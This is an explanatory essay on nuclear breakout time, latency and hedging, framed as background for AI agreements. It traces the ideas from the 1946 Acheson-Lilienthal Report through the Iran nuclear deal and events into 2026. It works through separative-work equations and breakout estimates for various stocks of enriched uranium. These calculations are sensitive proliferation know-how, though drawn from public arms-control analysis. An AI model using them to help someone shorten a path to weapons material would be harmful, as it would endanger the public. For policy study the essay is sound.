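# Breakout time, nuclear latency and the Iran nuclear deal, with their use for AI agreements

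## Basic concepts: enriched uranium, breakout time and latency

Breakout time is the time a state would need to produce enough weapons-grade material for one nuclear weapon. It excludes the time needed to build the weapon itself. Diplomats and analysts use the term mostly for Iran, where the material is enriched uranium. In July 2015 Iran and six other governments concluded the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action (JCPOA), which limited Iran's nuclear program and so lengthened the estimated breakout time from two or three months to about a year. The United States left the deal in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants in June 2025, and inspectors have not been able to account for its most highly enriched uranium since. Researchers who study possible agreements to limit advanced artificial intelligence have looked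 for a comparable estimate of how long a country would need to gain a dangerous lead by breaking such an agreement or by hiding a project from the other parties.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the UN's nuclear watchdog in Vienna, inspects nuclear material and facilities and answers to a board of 35 member states. In the talks of 2013 to 2015, Iran negotiated with the European Union and the P5+1, which consists of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council (the United States, Britain, France, Russia and China) plus Germany.

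### Uranium and enrichment

Natural uranium is a mixture of isotopes, atoms of the same element that differ in their number of neutrons and so, slightly, in weight. About 99.3 percent of it is uranium-238 and about 0.7 percent is uranium-235. Uranium-235 matters because neutrons of any speed can split its nucleus. Each split releases energy and two or three neutrons, which can split other nuclei in a chain reaction. Uranium-238 splits only when a fast neutron hits it, and it often absorbs neutrons without splitting.

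A reactor has to keep the chain reaction going at a steady rate. Its designers can use water or graphite to slow the neutrons, which makes the neutrons far more likely to split uranium-235. A few percent of that isotope is then enough, and some reactors run on natural uranium. A bomb has to complete its reaction in about a millionth of a second, before the explosion blows the material apart. That leaves no time to slow the neutrons, and any uranium-238 in the metal hinders the reaction, so weapon designers want uranium that is nearly all uranium-235.

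Uranium's enrichment level is its percentage of uranium-235. Samore (2015), in *The Iran Nuclear Deal*, a guide from Harvard's Belfer Center, gives the usual ranges: low-enriched uranium (LEU) for power reactors, anything from natural uranium to about 90 percent for research reactors, and typically about 90 percent for weapons. The IAEA, in its 2022 Safeguards Glossary, sets the boundary between LEU and highly enriched uranium (HEU) at 20 percent. It classes HEU as "direct use material", which a state could use in an explosive device without further enrichment. However, a bomb made from 20 percent uranium would be impractically large, and "weapons-grade" means about 90 percent.

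Enrichment plants process uranium in the form of uranium hexafluoride (UF6), a compound of uranium and fluorine. It is solid at room temperature and turns to gas with gentle heating, so operators can run it through their machines as a gas and then store it as a solid in steel cylinders. Many reports therefore give Iran's stocks in kilograms of hexafluoride, of which only about two thirds is uranium.

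A gas centrifuge separates the two isotopes. It is a tall, thin cylinder that spins at very high speed inside a vacuum casing, pressing the gas outward. Molecules containing uranium-238 are about one percent heavier, so they collect a little more densely at the wall, while those containing uranium-235 stay a little nearer the center. One pipe draws off gas slightly richer in uranium-235, and another draws off gas slightly poorer in it.

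A single centrifuge enriches uranium only slightly, so engineers connect many of them into a cascade. Each stage enriches the output of the one before, while the gas with less uranium-235 flows back to an earlier stage. The waste that leaves the cascade, called "tails", still typically contains 0.3 to 0.4 percent uranium-235, according to Simon Henderson of the Washington Institute, a think tank.

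Analysts measure enrichment effort in separative work units (SWU). A SWU is roughly a fixed amount of sorting one isotope from the other. The number needed depends on the amount of material produced and on the enrichment levels of the feed, the product and the tails. Analysts also rate centrifuges by the SWU they deliver in a year. Henderson puts Iran's basic model, the IR-1, at about 1, and two later models, the IR-2m and IR-4, at 3 to 5. In the Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, Olli Heinonen, a former head of safeguards at the IAEA, calculates that producing enough material for one weapon from natural uranium takes about 5,000 SWU.

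Most of that work comes at the beginning. In natural uranium, about seven of every 1,000 atoms are uranium-235. If none of those seven are lost in the tails, a plant has to remove about 965 atoms of uranium-238 to reach 20 percent, and about 27 more to reach 90 percent. Work in SWU is not a simple count of atoms removed, but it follows the same pattern. Enrichment to 20 percent takes about 90 percent of the effort required to reach weapons grade, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program* (2020).

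### One weapon's worth

An estimate of breakout time also needs a figure for "enough" material. Analysts use the IAEA's significant quantity, the approximate amount of nuclear material with which a state's ability to make a nuclear explosive device cannot be ruled out. For HEU, this is 25 kg of contained uranium-235. That is about 28 kg of uranium metal at 90 percent enrichment, or about 40 kg of hexafluoride at the same level, by Samore's conversion.

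The 25 kg refers to the uranium-235 alone, though some sources, including the Arms Control Association, loosely write "25 kg of HEU". Uranium containing 25 kg of uranium-235 weighs about 42 kg at 60 percent enrichment and 125 kg at 20 percent, so the gap between the two weights grows as the enrichment level falls.

The significant quantity is a convention for planning inspections. It allows for losses in manufacture, and it is neither a critical mass (the least material that will sustain a chain reaction) nor the least that a skilled weapon designer could use. Moore (2025), in *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, complains that writers often mistake it for a minimum. Moore points out that the US Department of Energy uses 4 kg for plutonium, while the IAEA uses 8 kg. The IAEA times its visits so that a state cannot divert a significant quantity between them, so halving the plutonium figure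 would require about twice as many inspections. The agency is already short of money.

The amount of uranium-235 Iran would need for a bomb is therefore debatable. Samore acknowledges that Iran could in theory build a device with less than 25 kg. The Arms Control Association says a country building its first bomb would probably need the full 25 kg or more, because some material is wasted in manufacturing. Nearly everyone still uses 25 kg in their calculations, which at least makes their estimates comparable.

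### Breakout time, sneak-out, weaponization and latency

Henderson notes that "breakout" may refer to a state breaking out of its legal commitments under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which Iran ratified in 1970 and which bars it from acquiring nuclear weapons. Breakout time is a technical estimate of how long a state would take to produce one significant quantity of weapons-grade uranium, counted from when it turns its known enrichment plants and stocks to that purpose. The estimate depends on the number and performance of the centrifuges, the arrangement of the cascades, and the amount of enriched uranium the state already has. It measures capacity, and a state with a short breakout time may have no plan to use that capacity.

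Sneak-out is the production of weapons material at secret sites. Heinonen writes that a state could either build an entire hidden supply chain, from uranium mine to enrichment plant, or make LEU at a plant that inspectors know about and take it to a small secret plant for the last stage. He expected inspectors to notice an open breakout at a declared Iranian plant within about two weeks at worst, but he called sneak-out the hardest violation to detect. A breakout estimate covers only the plants and stocks that analysts know of, so it does not measure the risk of sneak-out. Heinonen also uses the term "creep-out" for when a state slowly lets a permitted stock grow past its agreed limit.

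Weaponization is the work of turning weapons-grade material into a usable weapon. Engineers have to convert the hexafluoride to metal, shape the metal into a core, and fit it together with explosives and detonators, which another team may have developed in parallel. To put the weapon on a missile, they also have to make it small and light enough. Samore points out that this work is a difficult target for intelligence agencies because it needs few people and little infrastructure.

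Estimates of how long weaponization would take vary widely, mostly because they assume different amounts of preparation. The IAEA estimates one to three weeks to turn a pure HEU compound into finished metal parts, but this assumes that the state has all the necessary facilities, has rehearsed the process with substitute materials, and has built and tested every non-nuclear component. It also excludes final assembly. The Arms Control Association cites former US officials who thought weaponization could take Iran about a year, and a leaked Israeli assessment from 2020 that put a finished bomb about two years away. Breakout times of a few weeks, when reported in headlines as the time "to a bomb", do not include weaponization.

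A state has nuclear latency when it has the technology and material to build nuclear weapons fairly quickly but has not built them. Latency arises because a plant that enriches uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs. Pilat's *Exploring Nuclear Latency* summarizes an October 2014 workshop in Washington, where participants agreed that latency alone is not evidence of a state's intentions. Many thought Japan had a great deal of latency because it has its own nuclear fuel cycle, delivery systems and experts. One participant said Japan had acquired the technology for industry and prestige and had never decided to build a weapon. Brazil, whose navy runs a long-standing fuel program, was another example of latency. One speaker distinguished latency from "hedging", in which a state also works on such things as weaponization in case it later wants a bomb.

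Two states can have the same latency but very different breakout times. For example, two states might have identical enrichment plants, each able to deliver 6,000 SWU a year. Both have uranium and experienced engineers, neither has a bomb, and they know the same amount about designing one. One common test of latency is whether a state has a working plant that can make bomb material, and by that test the two are equal. But the first state stores only natural uranium, while the second has stockpiled at least 130 kg of uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, which it says it needs for research reactors.

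A kilogram of 90 percent uranium takes about 170 SWU to produce from natural uranium and about 18 SWU from uranium at 19.75 percent, according to Henderson, who used a spreadsheet by the physicist Richard Garwin. For one significant quantity, the first state therefore needs roughly 4,700 SWU, which would take its plant nine and a half months. The second needs roughly 500 SWU, which would take a month. Both times assume that every machine works perfectly, which never happens in practice. If the second state diluted its stock back to natural uranium, its breakout time would also rise to nine and a half months, though it would still have all its machines and knowledge.

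Plutonium, the other usual bomb material, forms in reactor fuel and must be separated from the spent fuel. Before the deal, Iran had no plant to do this, and its reactor at Arak, the most likely source of plutonium, was years from completion. The deal then required Iran to redesign that reactor and send its spent fuel abroad, so estimates of Iran's breakout time are about uranium.

### Turning points, 2002 to 2026

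Most of the dates up to the spring of 2026 are in The Journal's *A history of Iran's nuclear program and tensions with the US* (2026), an Associated Press timeline.

- **August 2002:** Western intelligence services and an Iranian opposition group reveal a secret enrichment plant at Natanz.
- **October 2003:** Iran suspends enrichment under international pressure.
- **February 2006:** Iran announces that it will start enriching again.
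- **November 2013:** Iran and the P5+1 reach an interim deal.
- **14 July 2015:** Iran and the P5+1 announce the JCPOA.
- **8 May 2018:** President Donald Trump withdraws the United States from the JCPOA.
- **8 May 2019:** Iran announces that it will begin to back away from the deal.
- **16 April 2021:** Iran begins enriching uranium to 60 percent.
- **13 to 24 June 2025:** Israel attacks Iran; on 22 June the United States bombs three nuclear sites.
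- **28 September 2025:** UN sanctions on Iran return through "snapback", a procedure in which no permanent member of the Security Council can veto their return.
- **28 February 2026:** The United States and Israel go to war with Iran; a ceasefire follows in early April.
- **17 June 2026:** The US and Iranian presidents sign a memorandum that allows 60 days to negotiate a nuclear deal and provides for Iran to dilute its enriched uranium, according to Davenport (2026), in *Fighting Mars U.S.-Iranian Pledges to End War, Restart Nuclear Talks*.
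- **August 2026:** The 60 days run out without a deal, as reported by Davenport (2026), in *Trump Threatens Economic Warfare on Iran*.
- **9 September 2026:** The IAEA's board reports Iran to the Security Council, for the first time in 20 years according to ABC News' *UN nuclear watchdog board reports Iran to the UN Security Council* (2026).
- **19 November 2026:** Four Western governments press Iran to let inspectors into the bombed sites, which they have not entered since the strikes of June 2025, according to Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear sites*.

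## From warning time to nuclear latency: the ideas since 1946

### The Acheson-Lilienthal Report

In January 1946, five months after the bombing of Hiroshima, the US Secretary of State asked a committee under Dean Acheson to study how governments might control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants: David Lilienthal, head of the Tennessee Valley Authority, the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, and three industrial executives. In March they delivered *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946), which historians usually call the Acheson-Lilienthal Report. They wrote that any adequate plan must provide "unambiguous and reliable danger signals" if a nation takes steps toward atomic war, early enough for other nations to act.

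The consultants first looked for a system of inspection that would do this, but they unanimously gave up on the idea. Peaceful and military programs use the same mines, plants and reactors for most of the process, so inspectors would have to judge a government's intentions. Guarding one enrichment plant of the type then in use would take an estimated 300 inspectors. Inspectors would also fall behind the science, and nobody can look intelligently for a factory that works on a principle they have never heard of. As long as rival nations ran their own plants, each would suspect the others of cheating and have a reason to start its own secret program.

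Their alternative was an Atomic Development Authority under the United Nations. It would own the world's uranium mines, enrichment plants and plutonium-producing reactors, while nations would run only safer facilities, such as small research reactors, under license. Any uranium mine or enrichment plant outside the authority's control would be illegal whatever its purpose, so inspectors would only have to find one to recognize cheating.

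A government could still seize the authority's plants on its own territory, and the consultants did not think a UN guard could stop it. They proposed spreading the plants and stockpiles among nations so that a state that seized those on its territory would gain no lead over the others. The authority would keep its stocks small and, where practicable, in forms unsuitable for bombs. Under these conditions, according to *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, a state would need "a year or more" after a seizure to produce enough weapons to affect the outcome of a war.

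The consultants gave no calculation for their one-year estimate, and they noted that secrecy had kept some of their facts out of print. Nearly seventy years later, the negotiators of the Iran deal also aimed for a year, but they were measuring breakout time, which runs only until a state has the material for one weapon. The 1946 estimate ran until a state had a militarily important number of finished weapons.

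The consultants placed some hope in "denaturing", which meant mixing plutonium or uranium-235 with another isotope of the same element to spoil it as an explosive. They thought a state that diverted denatured fuel from a power reactor might need two or three years to make a small number of weapons. Newspaper readers overestimated this protection, so General Leslie Groves, who had run the wartime bomb project, called together twelve of its scientists to clarify it. In a statement published in the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), a press release of 9 April, they estimated that a state would need one to three years to build plants to remove the added isotope and process enough material for a significant number of bombs. But if such plants might already exist, they wrote, it would be unwise to count on even one year. Modern breakout estimates also depend on there being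 no unknown plants.

The United States presented a revised version to the UN in June 1946 as the Baruch Plan, and the Soviet Union rejected it.

### Wohlstetter: close to a bomb within the rules

Thirty years later, the strategist Albert Wohlstetter argued that governments had ended up with the system the consultants had thought unworkable, in which nations ran their own dangerous plants and inspectors checked the accounts. Wohlstetter, who had made his name at the RAND Corporation with studies of surprise attack, published "Spreading the Bomb without Quite Breaking the Rules" in the magazine *Foreign Policy* in the winter of 1976/77. *Nuclear Heuristics* (Zarate and Sokolski, 2009) reprints it with his other work.

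He began with the purpose of safeguards, the IAEA's system of accounts and inspections, which is to give timely warning. If a state legally holds material that is days or weeks away from use in a bomb, inspectors can keep perfect accounts of it and still give no useful warning. Yet the rules of the time let states without nuclear weapons hold such material. Between mid-1968 and the spring of 1976, the United States exported 697 kg of HEU and 104 kg of separated plutonium to Japan, and more than three times as much of each to West Germany. By the IAEA's yardstick of 8 kg per weapon, the plutonium alone was enough for 13 weapons in Japan and 43 in West Germany.

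A government could therefore get most of the way to a bomb without breaking a rule or deciding to build one. "It can change its mind or it can make up its mind later," Wohlstetter wrote. He thought public debate focused too much on diversion, in which a state secretly removes material from its declared stocks, and too little on the stocks that states could build up openly. Bringing more countries into the NPT or improving inspections would not stop a state from getting close to a bomb this way.

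Wohlstetter compared three forms in which a state might hold plutonium:

- **In spent reactor fuel.** The state would have to handle tons of intensely radioactive fuel by remote control, in a plant costing $75 million to $100 million.
- **In fresh fuel that mixes plutonium with uranium.** This fuel is much less radioactive, and a laboratory costing about $235,000 could extract 5 kg of plutonium a day.
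- **As a separated compound.** Technicians could turn it into metal within a week, using sealed glove boxes instead of heavy shielding.

Officials and reactor builders replied that plutonium from power reactors made poor bombs. Fuel that stays in a reactor for long accumulates plutonium-240, which emits stray neutrons. These can start the chain reaction before the explosive charges have fully compressed the metal, which makes the explosion smaller. Wohlstetter answered by citing a memorandum Oppenheimer wrote just before the attack on Nagasaki. Even with very pure plutonium, Oppenheimer put the chance of a reduced explosion at 12 percent, and the chance of one below 1,000 tons of TNT at 2 percent. But he did not expect much less than 1,000 tons unless some component failed. Wohlstetter concluded that more plutonium-240 would make a weak explosion more likely but would hardly lower that minimum.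 The damage would also shrink less than the yield, since a 1,000-ton explosion still devastates a quarter of the area that an 8,000-ton explosion does.

Wohlstetter did not think that every state able to build a bomb would do so. In 1960 the novelist and scientist C. P. Snow had said that a dozen or more states could have bombs within perhaps six years, but only three more countries tested one in the 22 years after Britain's first test. Wohlstetter wrote that forecasters had looked at technical competence when political will mattered more. He worried that a growing number of states would need only a small push to finish building a bomb, which he called a "Damoclean overhang". He wanted suppliers to redraw the line between permitted and forbidden activities so that every permitted activity left adequate warning.

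Many governments objected that the NPT guaranteed them peaceful nuclear technology. Wohlstetter replied that exporters had discovered a right to "Life, Liberty, and the Pursuit of Plutonium" (quoted in Lewis (2009), *Albert Wohlstetter on Proliferation*). The widespread trade in plutonium fuel that he feared mostly did not develop. President Jimmy Carter halted commercial reprocessing (the separation of plutonium from spent fuel) in the United States in 1977, and South Korea, under American pressure, had already dropped its plan to buy a French reprocessing plant. Wohlstetter's argument applies equally to uranium enrichment, which the NPT also does not forbid.

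### The IAEA puts numbers on timely warning

The IAEA set the first official standard based on time to a bomb. The objective of its model agreement with NPT members is the "timely detection" of the diversion of "significant quantities" of nuclear material, but the drafters defined neither term. An advisory group of technical experts proposed numbers in 1977. According to *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* (Cochran 2005), the group offered them as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, and the agency accepted them as such.

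The IAEA defines the conversion time as the time a state would need to turn a given material into the metal components of a bomb, with everything else prepared in advance. In the 2001 edition of its Safeguards Glossary, the IAEA says the time allowed for detecting a diversion should roughly match the conversion time, and sets a "timeliness detection goal" for each category of material. The table combines those goals with the significant quantities and conversion times in the 2022 edition. Uranium-233 is a bomb material that reactors can make from the metal thorium.

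| Material | Significant quantity | Conversion time | Timeliness goal (2001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plutonium, HEU or uranium-233, as metal | 8 kg of plutonium or uranium-233; 25 kg of uranium-235 in HEU | 7 to 10 days | 1 month |
| The same materials in unirradiated compounds or mixtures, including fresh plutonium fuel | As above | 1 to 3 weeks | 1 month |
| The same materials in irradiated fuel | As above | 1 to 3 months | 3 months |
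| LEU, natural uranium or thorium | 75 kg of uranium-235 in LEU; 10 tonnes of natural uranium; 20 tonnes of thorium | 3 to 12 months | 1 year |

The goals determine how often inspectors visit. The agency may allow itself more time where it has concluded that a state has no undeclared material or activities.

Cochran, a physicist at the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental group, thought the shortest conversion time was realistic. He reconstructed the schedule for the Hiroshima bomb and found that Los Alamos must have made the last of its uranium parts in nine days or less. The one-month goal puzzled him, because a state could finish its metal parts about three weeks before the inspectors were due to notice anything missing. He also thought a month was far too short for diplomacy, because the agency's staff could not write their report, take it to the board and have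 the board refer it to the Security Council in that time. He added that tight budgets and resistance from member states kept inspections less frequent than the goals required.

More frequent visits cannot solve the second problem. If a state can turn its material into a bomb in a week, even an inspector who lives at the plant can give only a week's warning. To provide more warning, an agreement has to keep the state further from weapons-usable material, as the consultants of 1946 and Wohlstetter both proposed.

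The table also puts uranium enriched to 19.75 percent, just below the boundary between LEU and HEU, in the same category as natural uranium, although most of the enrichment work is already done. Cochran calculated that one LEU significant quantity of 20 percent uranium would yield about 80 kg of weapons-grade uranium after further enrichment, or three times the significant quantity for HEU. A breakout estimate avoids this problem because it starts from the actual enrichment level.

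By then the type of machine had become important too. Cochran quotes the physicist Marvin Miller, who listed breakout among the dangers of centrifuge plants because a state can switch them to weapons-grade production quickly. A centrifuge plant needs hours to settle into full production after such a change, while the older gaseous diffusion plants, which force the gas through porous barriers, typically need months because they hold so much uranium.

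### Hedging as a strategy

Wohlstetter had mostly treated nearness to the bomb as a by-product of civil nuclear power. Later scholars asked why a government might choose to stop just short of building one. Ariel Levite, an Israeli scholar and nuclear official, gave the standard account in *Never Say Never Again* (2002), a study of states that had turned back from building weapons. He defined nuclear hedging as a state's strategy of keeping, or appearing to keep, a realistic option to acquire nuclear weapons within several weeks to a few years, using its own technical capacity. Hedging helped him explain why many governments had slowed or stopped their programs without clearly renouncing the bomb. They could satisfy their allies and avoid the cost of an arsenal while keeping the option to build one later.

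Levite's leading example was Japan. It has been an NPT member since 1976, relies on American nuclear protection, and has a policy of neither possessing nor making nuclear weapons. It also owns about 45 tonnes of separated plutonium, or more than 5,000 significant quantities, most of it stored in Britain and France. It is harder to establish whether this amounts to a strategy. In 1969 a planning group in the Foreign Ministry wrote that Japan should stay unarmed for the time being but keep the economic and technical potential to make nuclear weapons, which supports Levite's reading. But Japan's electricity companies also had commercial reasons to want plutonium fuel, which fits the view of the participant in Pilat's workshop who saw only industry and prestige behind Japan's program.

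The political scientist Vipin Narang, in *Seeking the Bomb* (2022), divided hedgers by what holds them back. A technical hedger builds a civil program that would be useful for weapons but does little or no work on the weapons themselves. An insurance hedger, such as Japan, fears that its protector may abandon it and prepares to build weapons quickly if that happens. A hard hedger does much of the work toward a weapon, but its leaders have not agreed to finish it. India was in this position for years after its 1974 nuclear test. Narang's types help interpret breakout estimates, since a shorter time could reflect a commercial decision, anxiety about an ally or a half-finished weapons program.

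### Does latency protect a state or endanger it?

*Almost Nuclear* (2015), by Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach, gave researchers the list of latent states they needed to test the effects of latency. It covers enrichment and reprocessing plants, from laboratories to commercial factories, that more than thirty countries operated between 1939 and 2012. Fuhrmann and Tkach chose these plants because making the fissile material is usually the hardest part of building a bomb. Other researchers could then match the list, year by year, with records of military disputes, sanctions and aid. In a first test, Fuhrmann and Tkach found signs that latent states were less often the targets of military disputes.

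In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), by contrast, Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark concluded that latency did not reliably bring the security and bargaining advantages that people associate with nuclear weapons, and that it had political disadvantages of its own.

Tristan Volpe offered a possible explanation for such mixed results in *Leveraging Latency* (2023), which relies on case studies of Japan, West Germany, North Korea and Iran. A state that wants concessions in return for staying unarmed has to convince others that it could build a bomb and that it won't if it gets what it wants. If it has too little technology, its threat isn't believable, and if it has too much, other states will doubt its promise. Volpe therefore expects a state to have the most leverage around the point when it is gaining the ability to produce bomb material. North Korea's 1994 agreement with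 the United States fits this account. North Korea had a working reactor and a reprocessing plant but had made little plutonium, and it was promised two power reactors and regular deliveries of fuel oil in return for freezing these facilities.

Fuhrmann returned to the question in *Influence Without Arms* (2024), which described three ways an unarmed state might deter an attack. It could threaten to build a bomb in response, it could build one during a long war and use it, or its enemy might be unsure whether it already had one. The second way depends on time, because a state that needs three years to build a bomb can hardly deter an enemy who expects to win in three weeks. Fuhrmann concluded from statistics and case studies that latency can strengthen deterrence and give a state more influence, but that it can also provoke conflict and arms races. He thinks the benefits are more likely when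 a state shows restraint and is not actively seeking a weapon.

Some cases support those who stress the dangers of latency. Israel bombed a reactor in Iraq in 1981 and another in Syria in 2007 before either had started operating, which suggests that a state may be in most danger while it is still approaching latency. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 do not fit that pattern, since Iran had been running enrichment plants for years. A state may also face sanctions. The United States cut off aid to Pakistan in 1979 over its enrichment program, under a 1976 law. It resumed the aid after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, when getting Pakistan's help became a higher priority than punishing it.

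None of this evidence is strong enough to settle the dispute. Only about twenty latent states have never built nuclear weapons. Several of them, including Japan, West Germany and the Netherlands, have been under American protection, so it is difficult to tell whether their enemies feared the weapons these countries might build or the ones the United States already had. A dataset may contain hundreds of yearly entries, but Japan in 1985 and Japan in 1986 are not really two separate tests. Successful deterrence is also hard to observe, because attacks that never happened do not appear in the records.

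It is also hard to decide which facilities to count. If the list includes laboratories, a state with a few shielded rooms for handling spent fuel counts as latent, just like a state with an industrial enrichment plant. A stricter list leaves even fewer cases. A yes-or-no measure also cannot show whether a breakout time of one month deters or provokes more than a breakout time of one year.

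## 2002 to 2013: Iran's centrifuges and the calculation of breakout time

Under a yes-or-no test, Iran had nuclear latency from October 2003, when it started up a pilot enrichment plant at Natanz, and still had it ten years later. But its breakout time shrank over that decade, and by autumn 2013 most published estimates were between one and three months. Analysts outside government could estimate breakout time themselves because the IAEA reported every few months how many centrifuges Iran had and how much enriched uranium it held.

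### Iran's program up to November 2013

In February 2007, Iran began feeding uranium into the main plant at Natanz, a site that had become public in 2002. The plant's IR-1 centrifuges followed a 1970s design that Iran had acquired from a Pakistani smuggling network, according to the Arms Control Association's *IAEA Rebukes Iran Over Secret Facility*. The number of machines enriching uranium there reached 4,920 in June 2009, fell to 3,772 by the following January, and climbed to 9,156 by August 2012. The fall came around the time that Stuxnet, a computer worm usually attributed to the United States and Israel, was damaging centrifuges at the plant. These counts come from *Iran's Nuclear Potential Before the Implementation of the Nuclear Agreement*, a compilation of IAEA reports by the Wisconsin Project, a research group in Washington. The UN Security Council had meanwhile imposed several rounds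 of sanctions. The Congressional Research Service (2017) found evidence that outside pressure slowed the program, but Iran kept enriching uranium and installing machines.

On 25 September 2009, the United States, Britain and France revealed that Iran was building a second enrichment plant at Fordow, near Qom, according to Iran Watch's *Clandestine Uranium Enrichment Site Exposed*. Iran had written to the IAEA about the plant four days earlier. It had room for about 3,000 centrifuges. In February 2010, Iran also began enriching uranium to nearly 20 percent, at first with one cascade of 164 centrifuges in its pilot plant. President Mahmoud Ahmadinejad said the material would fuel a research reactor in Tehran, according to Iran Watch's *Iran Begins Production of 20 Percent Enriched Uranium* (2010).

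The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2013) lists Iran's centrifuges and enriched uranium in November 2013, days before the interim deal. Iran had installed 15,420 IR-1s and 1,008 of the more powerful IR-2ms in the main Natanz plant, 2,710 IR-1s at Fordow, and 328 in the production area of the pilot plant. The total was 19,466, excluding those in the research area. About half of them were enriching uranium, and none of the IR-2ms in the main plant had ever received uranium. Iran held 7,154 kg of uranium hexafluoride enriched to less than 5 percent and about 196 kg enriched to nearly 20 percent.

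### The separative work equation

An enrichment plant splits one stream of uranium into two. Let F, P and T stand for the masses of the feed, the product and the tails, and f, p and t for the fraction of uranium-235 in each. No uranium disappears along the way, and no uranium-235 does either, which gives two equations:

F = P + T

fF = pP + tT

Together they fix the amount of feed the plant needs for each kilogram of product:

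F/P = (p − t) / (f − t)

The plant's effort depends on how thoroughly it sorts the isotopes. Physicists measure the sorting with a "value function", in which x is the fraction of uranium-235 and ln is the natural logarithm:

V(x) = (2x − 1) ln(x / (1 − x))

V is zero for a half-and-half mixture and rises as either isotope comes to dominate. It treats the two isotopes alike, so uranium at 10 percent has the same value as uranium at 90 percent. The separative work is the value of everything that comes out of the plant minus the value of what went in:

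SWU = P × V(p) + T × V(t) − F × V(f)

When the masses are in kilograms, the result is in SWU, the unit analysts use to rate centrifuges. Energy Education's *Separative work unit* gives the same equations with a reactor-fuel example.

### From natural uranium to 90 percent

Suppose a plant makes 1 kg of uranium at 90 percent from natural uranium, which contains 0.711 percent uranium-235, and leaves 0.3 percent in the tails. The mass balance gives 0.897 / 0.00411, or about 218 kg of feed, of which about 217 kg ends up as tails. The values are 1.758 for the product, 5.771 for the tails and 4.869 for the feed, so:

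SWU = 1.758 + (217.25 × 5.771) − (218.25 × 4.869) ≈ 193

A significant quantity (27.8 kg of uranium at this level) therefore takes about 5,400 SWU, or about 4,800 if an analyst treats 25 kg as the total weight of the uranium. Heinonen's figure of 5,000 lies between the two.

The work required also depends on how much uranium-235 is left in the tails. Henderson's figure of 170 SWU per kilogram is lower than 193 only because he assumed tails of 0.4 percent. The plant in his calculation does less work but uses 288 kg of natural uranium for each kilogram of product, instead of 218. An operator with uranium to spare can therefore save time by leaving more uranium-235 in the tails.

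Most of the work of enrichment goes into removing uranium-235 from the large amount of uranium that ends up as waste. Natural uranium has a higher value than weapons-grade uranium because it is already more than 99 percent uranium-238, so turning 1 kg of it into 1 kg of weapons-grade material lowers its value by about 3. Each of the other 217 kg gains about 0.9 in value as the plant removes some of its uranium-235.

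### Starting from enriched uranium

Once a plant has done that job, little material remains to process. A kilogram of weapons-grade uranium takes 218 kg of natural uranium, but only 28 kg of uranium at 3.5 percent, less than 5 kg at 20 percent, and 1.5 kg at 60 percent. The enrichment work still required falls along with the weight of the starting material. The table gives the results for all four starting levels, with tails of 0.3 percent. The last column shows the work divided by the yearly output of 9,000 IR-1s, roughly the number running at Natanz in 2013. At 0.75 to 1 SWU per machine per year, their combined output is 6,750 to 9,000 SWU a year.

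| Starting material | Feed per kg of 90 percent uranium | SWU per kg of 90 percent uranium | SWU for one significant quantity | Share of the work already done | Time with 9,000 IR-1s |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 218 kg | 193 | 5,400 | none | 7 to 10 months |
| 3.5 percent | 28 kg | 71 | 2,000 | 63 percent | 2.6 to 3.5 months |
| 20 percent | 4.6 kg | 18.5 | 510 | 90 percent | 3 to 4 weeks |
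| 60 percent | 1.5 kg | 4.5 | 126 | 98 percent | 5 to 7 days |

These times again assume that the centrifuges run perfectly and that there is enough starting material for a whole weapon. In 2013 Iran had plenty of uranium enriched to 3.5 percent but none to 60 percent.

Iran's 196 kg of hexafluoride enriched to 20 percent contained about 133 kg of uranium. By the same equation, enriching each kilogram of that uranium had taken about 38 SWU, or roughly 5,100 SWU for the whole stock. That is nearly all the work needed to produce a significant quantity from natural uranium, and the material would fit in a few steel cylinders.

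According to the table, producing the 27.8 kg of weapons-grade uranium needed for a weapon takes about 127 kg of uranium at 20 percent, slightly less than Iran had. But the Bipartisan Policy Center, a Washington think tank, put the minimum at 155 kg, and reported that Israel was believed to have drawn its "red line" for military action at the same amount. The estimates differ because the table assumes that the tails, the uranium left over from enrichment, are stripped down to 0.3 percent. A country in a hurry would stop sooner, and the 155 kg figure corresponds to tails of about 5 percent. Iran stayed below 155 kg by converting part of its output into oxide for reactor fuel. Its total production of nearly 20 percent hexafluoride had reached 410 kg, more than twice what remained in that form.

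### Why published estimates differ

Two estimates of the breakout time for 9,000 IR-1s and a stock of 3.5 percent uranium differed widely, though both were arithmetically correct. Heinonen's fact sheet for the Washington Institute gave three months. The Wisconsin Project gave 1.6 months, even though it rated each machine's output about a fifth lower than Heinonen did.

Heinonen's and the Wisconsin Project's estimates differ mostly because they made different assumptions about how much uranium a weapon requires and how much Iran would waste. Heinonen used 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, close to the IAEA's significant quantity. The Wisconsin Project assumed 16 kg in a finished weapon and a 20 percent loss in processing, so Iran had to produce only 20 kg. At 71 SWU per kilogram, that reduces the work from about 2,000 SWU to about 1,400. The Wisconsin Project also assumed tails of 1 percent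 instead of 0.3 percent. This uses more feed (36 kg for each kilogram of product instead of 28) but reduces the work to 48 SWU per kilogram, or 955 in all. Iran had enough feed for this, since it had several times the LEU it needed for one weapon. *Coming Up Short*, a 2026 essay that uses a deliberately simple model of breakout, goes further and assumes tails of 1.5 percent, which reduces the work to about 40 SWU per kilogram.

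An LEU stock therefore shortens breakout time in two ways. A stock large enough for one weapon saves the plant nearly two thirds of the enrichment work. With a larger stock, the operator can also extract only the uranium-235 that is easiest to separate and discard the rest.

#### Output per machine

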